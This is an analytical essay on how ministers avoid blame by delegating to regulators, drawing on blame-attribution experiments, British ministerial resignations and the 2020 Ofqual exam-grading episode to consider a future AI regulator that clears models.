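Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, set out the best-known theory of how politicians avoid blame in *The Blame Game* (2011). Voters remember failures longer than successes, so politicians care more about avoiding blame than earning credit. They can argue that the harm was small or unavoidable, or choose policies that are less likely to go visibly wrong. They can also use what Hood calls an "agency strategy" and make someone else responsible, for example by delegating to an agency or hiring a company.

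If Hood is right, ministers would want an AI regulator to clear models, because a bad clearance could end a career, but they would still want to announce new data centres themselves. In the Institute of Regulation's podcast episode *Why do regulators get blamed?*, the political scientist Matthew Flinders described how ministers keep many indirect controls over regulators they call independent, then cite that independence to avoid blame when something goes wrong.

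One reply is that governments create agencies for reasons other than avoiding blame. An AI regulator could offer expertise, steadier policy and some distance from the companies, which would justify creating it even if no minister feared blame. A minister who benefits from delegating did not necessarily delegate for that reason.

Another reply is that blame often returns to the minister, which Hood himself calls "blame reversion". Suppose a minister who keeps a power has a 90% chance of a success worth 1 unit of credit and a 10% chance of a failure that brings 20 units of blame. The minister loses 1.1 units on average (0.9 − 2). If delegation halves both the credit and the blame, the average loss falls to 0.55. But if it halves only the credit, and all the blame returns, the loss rises to 1.55. Delegation is then a poor way to avoid blame, so the theory depends on whom people actually blame.

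Fear of blame can also affect a regulator before anything goes wrong. Martin Stanley, who ran Britain's postal regulator, said on the podcast that he struggled to think of overt cases of ministers turning on regulators. But he recalled that politicians in government and opposition had called for "light-touch" financial regulation before the 2008 crisis, and that the regulator had assured them it was as light-touch as possible. An AI regulator that expected ministers to blame it for delaying popular models might also regulate too lightly.

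### An experiment with damaged streets

*Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (James, Jilke and colleagues, 2016) tested Hood's idea on 1,000 people in England. Participants imagined living in a place where elected politicians used taxes to maintain the streets. They saw three photographs of badly damaged roads and, on average, rated the quality of the streets below 9 out of 100.

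The researchers then divided them at random into four groups of 250. The first group learned nothing about who managed the work. The second read that the politicians managed it day to day, the third that a unit inside the local government did, and the fourth that a private company did. Everyone rated how much the politicians were to blame, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely).

| What participants read about the management of the streets | Average blame of politicians |
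|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.4 |
| The politicians managed the work | 80.6 |
| A unit inside the local government managed it | 76.4 |
| A private company managed it | 77.9 |

Participants blamed politicians 4.2 points less when a unit managed the work than when the politicians did. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 7.8 points, so the true effect could be very small. Mentioning the unit did not reduce blame compared with saying nothing. The clearest result is that politicians who present themselves as managing a service attract about 5 points more blame when it fails. Andy Burnham may run a similar risk by chairing the Cabinet committee on AI.

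James and colleagues conclude that delegating to public managers reduces blame and that contracting with a company does not. Their evidence for this contrast is weak. The company reduced blame by 2.7 points compared with the politicians, which was not statistically significant. However, the difference between the company and the unit was not significant either. The four descriptions explained only about 1% of the variation in blame. Even with the unit in charge, participants put the politicians' blame above 76.

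### Later experiments

The same researchers have since produced mixed results on delegation, contracting and blame. *A cross-cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”* (Walker, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the streets experiment with 3,600 people in the original setting and in Hong Kong and South Korea. This time, contracting with a private company reduced blame, though the effects were typically weaker in East Asia. The larger sample makes this better evidence on contracting than the original experiment, and it supports Hood's argument.

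Evidence from other services is mixed. The University of Kansas' *Study shows governments escape blame by contracting services such as prisoner transport* (2023) reports American experiments in which governments got less blame for harm during transport when a contractor was driving the prisoners. But *Can Hierarchy Dodge Bullets?* found that hiring a private military company might increase blame for a failed operation, because the public thinks such companies do worse work. Marvel and Girth (2015) found only mixed support for the idea that politicians get less blame when more links separate them from the people who provide a service.

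Two studies come closer to the case of a technical regulator. *Heuristics and political accountability in complex governance* (2020) presented 1,105 American adults with failures in two federal programmes, one that lends to small businesses and one that inspects food and farm products. When participants could identify the administrator responsible, they tended to blame the politician less and were more willing to vote for them. This suggests that a regulator with a well-known head would protect a minister from blame better than one whose head is unknown.

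Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues (2025), in *Bank-Supervision in the EU and Blame Attribution in Germany*, studied bank supervision, a highly technical subject that few voters follow. European governments handed the supervision of their largest banks to an EU body after the banking crisis of 2010–12. The researchers asked 1,724 people in Germany to choose repeatedly between two imaginary political parties. They randomly varied whether each party was in government, whether taxpayers had rescued a bank, and whether national or EU authorities supervised the banks.

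A taxpayer-funded rescue reduced support for governing parties. The study reports a fall of 12 to 18 percent, but it appears to treat the coefficients of its statistical model as percentages. In a model of that type, coefficients of 0.12 to 0.18 imply a fall of about 5 to 7 percentage points at most.

EU supervision did not protect the government from losing support. According to the paper's summary, it made the loss worse, but the main test showed no statistically significant difference either way. The study measured support rather than blame, and participants turned against opposition parties after a rescue at least as much as against governing ones. Participants who knew that Germany's own bank regulator was independent were no more forgiving of the government. The study casts doubt on the idea that voters excuse ministers who delegate a technical task, but does not rule out a modest effect.

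### How far the results apply to AI

These experiments isolate the effect of one fact well. The researchers assign the descriptions at random, so a difference between groups probably comes from the description and not from who read it. The experiments show that information about who manages a service can change how people assign blame, usually by a little.

But people can see a damaged road, and most know roughly who should mend it. After a cyberattack that used an AI model, few would know that a regulator had cleared the model, or that a regulator existed. They would learn this from ministers, their opponents and journalists, who would already be arguing over who was to blame for the attack. In the streets experiment, participants read one neutral description and answered at once, without hearing anyone dispute it or seeing documents that came out later.

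The scale of harm differs too. A reduction of 4 points out of 100 might save a few council seats after a bad winter for roads, but it seems unlikely to save a minister after an attack that closed hospitals, though a survey about streets can't show this either way. The public might also blame the AI company first. The streets experiment is a poor guide to this because its private company worked for the local government, whereas a regulator would oversee an AI developer.

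James and colleagues also did not vary what the politicians had told the unit to do, which would be the most useful thing to test for an AI regulator. Researchers could describe the same missed danger to every participant, but tell some that the minister had set a lenient level of acceptable risk and others a strict one. If the two groups blamed the minister equally, voters would be responding to the minister's role rather than the minister's decisions.

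Voters also don't dismiss individual ministers. In Britain the prime minister does that, and the record of resignations gives a better idea of which failures have led to ministers losing their jobs.

### Why British ministers resign

Ministers rarely resign over administrative failures, and even more rarely over an agency's failures. A London School of Economics blog tabulates British ministerial resignations from 1945 to 2007 and suggests that a government could expect one or two in an average four-year term, mostly over policy or poor performance. That is at most about 2% of a government's roughly one hundred ministers. The Institute for Government counts 48 resignations under Boris Johnson, but 30 ministers left within five days in July 2022, when his government was collapsing.

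Many ministerial resignations have nothing to do with fault. According to the teaching site tutor2u, around two dozen ministers resigned in about 40 years because they could not support their own government's policy.

Other ministers resign because of what they told Parliament about a failure. Rudd resigned after inadvertently misleading a committee about targets for removing migrants. Beverley Hughes, an immigration minister, resigned in 2004 after giving a misleading impression of what she knew about visa fraud. These resignations roughly fit the Ministerial Code's emphasis on deliberate deceit, although neither woman admitted to it. A minister who never knew what the regulator was doing has less information to misrepresent.

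Estelle Morris is probably the closest modern example of a minister who resigned after an agency's failure. In September 2002, schools complained that exam boards had marked students down in A-levels, the exams that decide university places in England, to keep results in line with earlier years. Morris, the education secretary, dismissed Sir William Stubbs, who chaired the exams regulator. She resigned four weeks later, saying she had not been as effective as she wanted to be. The exams were only part of the reason, because she was also under pressure over missed targets for children's reading and arithmetic.

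Most calls for a minister to resign do not lead to an immediate resignation, but they can still shorten a career. *The Impact of Individual and Collective Performance on Ministerial Tenure* (Berlinski, Dewan and Dowding, 2009) examined how long British ministers served between 1945 and 1997, using calls for their resignation as a measure of performance. A 2007 paper on the same question, *Individual and Collective Performance and the Tenure of British Ministers 1945-1997*, found a "two-strike rule", under which ministers facing a second call were significantly more likely to leave office than those facing their first, however well the government as a whole was doing.

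Lord Wilson, reviewing a later book from this research, doubted that such methods could capture the complexity of ministers' lives. His doubt is reasonable, because a hostile newspaper can call for a competent minister to resign. But for the same reason, the number of such calls measures blame better than performance, and the research shows that repeated blame eventually matters.

Prime ministers have reasons both to dismiss a minister and to wait. Dewan and Dowding, in *The corrective effect of ministerial resignations on government popularity*, found that a resignation wins back some of the support lost to a scandal. But according to another LSE blog post, capable replacements become scarcer the longer a government lasts, so the prime minister has more reason to defend the ministers who remain. With delegation, a prime minister can let the head of the agency go instead of the minister.

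### The English school grades of 2020

In March 2020 the government closed England's schools because of Covid-19 and cancelled the summer exams. Ofqual, the exams regulator, is a non-ministerial department, the type of body for which ministers' accountability is weakest. On 31 March the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed Ofqual to have students graded on their teachers' judgement and other evidence, and to keep the spread of grades as similar as possible to that of earlier years. By law, Ofqual only had to have regard to this direction.

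For each subject, teachers submitted a grade for every student and ranked the students from strongest to weakest. Ofqual's statistical model then calculated how many of each grade a school should receive, based on the school's results in the previous three years and adjusted for how well that year's students had done in earlier exams. The model assigned those grades in rank order. If a school had gained no top grades in a subject for three years, its best student could be denied one however good she was.

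Past results are a poor predictor of grades in very small classes, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades for these with little or no change. Private schools have more small classes, and the share of their A-level grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges.

Students received their A-level results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39% of the teachers' grades, or about 280,000, mostly by one grade. Scotland had abandoned a similar system two days earlier, and Williamson had tried to prevent similar anger in England by promising that students could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual published the rules for these appeals on Saturday 15 August and withdrew them within hours. On Monday, after students had protested outside Williamson's department, he and Ofqual gave in, and students received their teacher's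 grade unless the model's was higher.

Only officials lost their jobs that month. Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, resigned on 25 August, and Stanley later said on the podcast that she had been "forced to resign". The next day the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the education department's permanent secretary, would leave because the Prime Minister wanted new leadership there. Johnson also told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. Williamson apologised and kept his post until a reshuffle in September 2021.

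| Decision | Who made it | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the exams | Williamson and the government | Williamson stayed for another 13 months |
| Keep grades close to earlier years | Williamson | As above |
| Choose how the model shared out the grades | Ofqual, under Collier and its chair, Roger Taylor | Collier resigned in August, and Taylor left at the end of the year |
| Run the department that advised the minister | Slater | The Prime Minister removed him |

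Much of the damage came from Williamson's aim, not from the algorithm. Teachers had put about 38% of A-level grades at A or above, compared with about 25% the year before. Any method that kept to the earlier figure had to move at least 13 in every 100 grades from A or above to a B or lower, and more across the lower boundaries. Ofqual could decide who lost out, but it could not follow Williamson's direction without disappointing many students.

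The aim was defensible, because students of 2020 would compete for university places and jobs with people who had sat exams. Williamson also had to act quickly in a pandemic. But he made a value judgement about how to balance fairness between year groups against fairness to individuals, and he abandoned it when he saw the results. The Commons Education Committee had already warned in July that the system could disadvantage some groups of students.

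Ofqual was at fault for other things, such as choosing to rely so heavily on each school's past results and treating small classes differently. It could also have told Williamson publicly that no model would do what he wanted without being seriously unfair to individuals. Taylor told the Education Committee in September that Ofqual had first advised holding exams with students spaced apart, and that Williamson had cancelled them without consulting Ofqual further. But Taylor accepted that it had been a fundamental mistake to believe the public would find the system acceptable.

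Collier therefore bore a real share of the responsibility when she resigned. It is less clear that Slater had decided anything Williamson had not. Opposition politicians and protesting students blamed Williamson and demanded that he go, but he kept his job at the time. In 2002, when fewer than 2,000 students had their grades raised after the inquiry, both the regulator's chair and the minister left within weeks. The two ministers' characters and Johnson's loyalties may explain the difference better than how power was divided.

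A minister could create the same trap for an AI regulator by telling it to delay no more models than it did last year. If this year's models were more dangerous, the regulator would have to clear some that it would have held back last year, and its officials would sign every clearance. After a disaster, the minister could blame the regulator's test and accept the chief executive's resignation. The committee should first ask to see the instruction, then ask whether any test could have met it safely.
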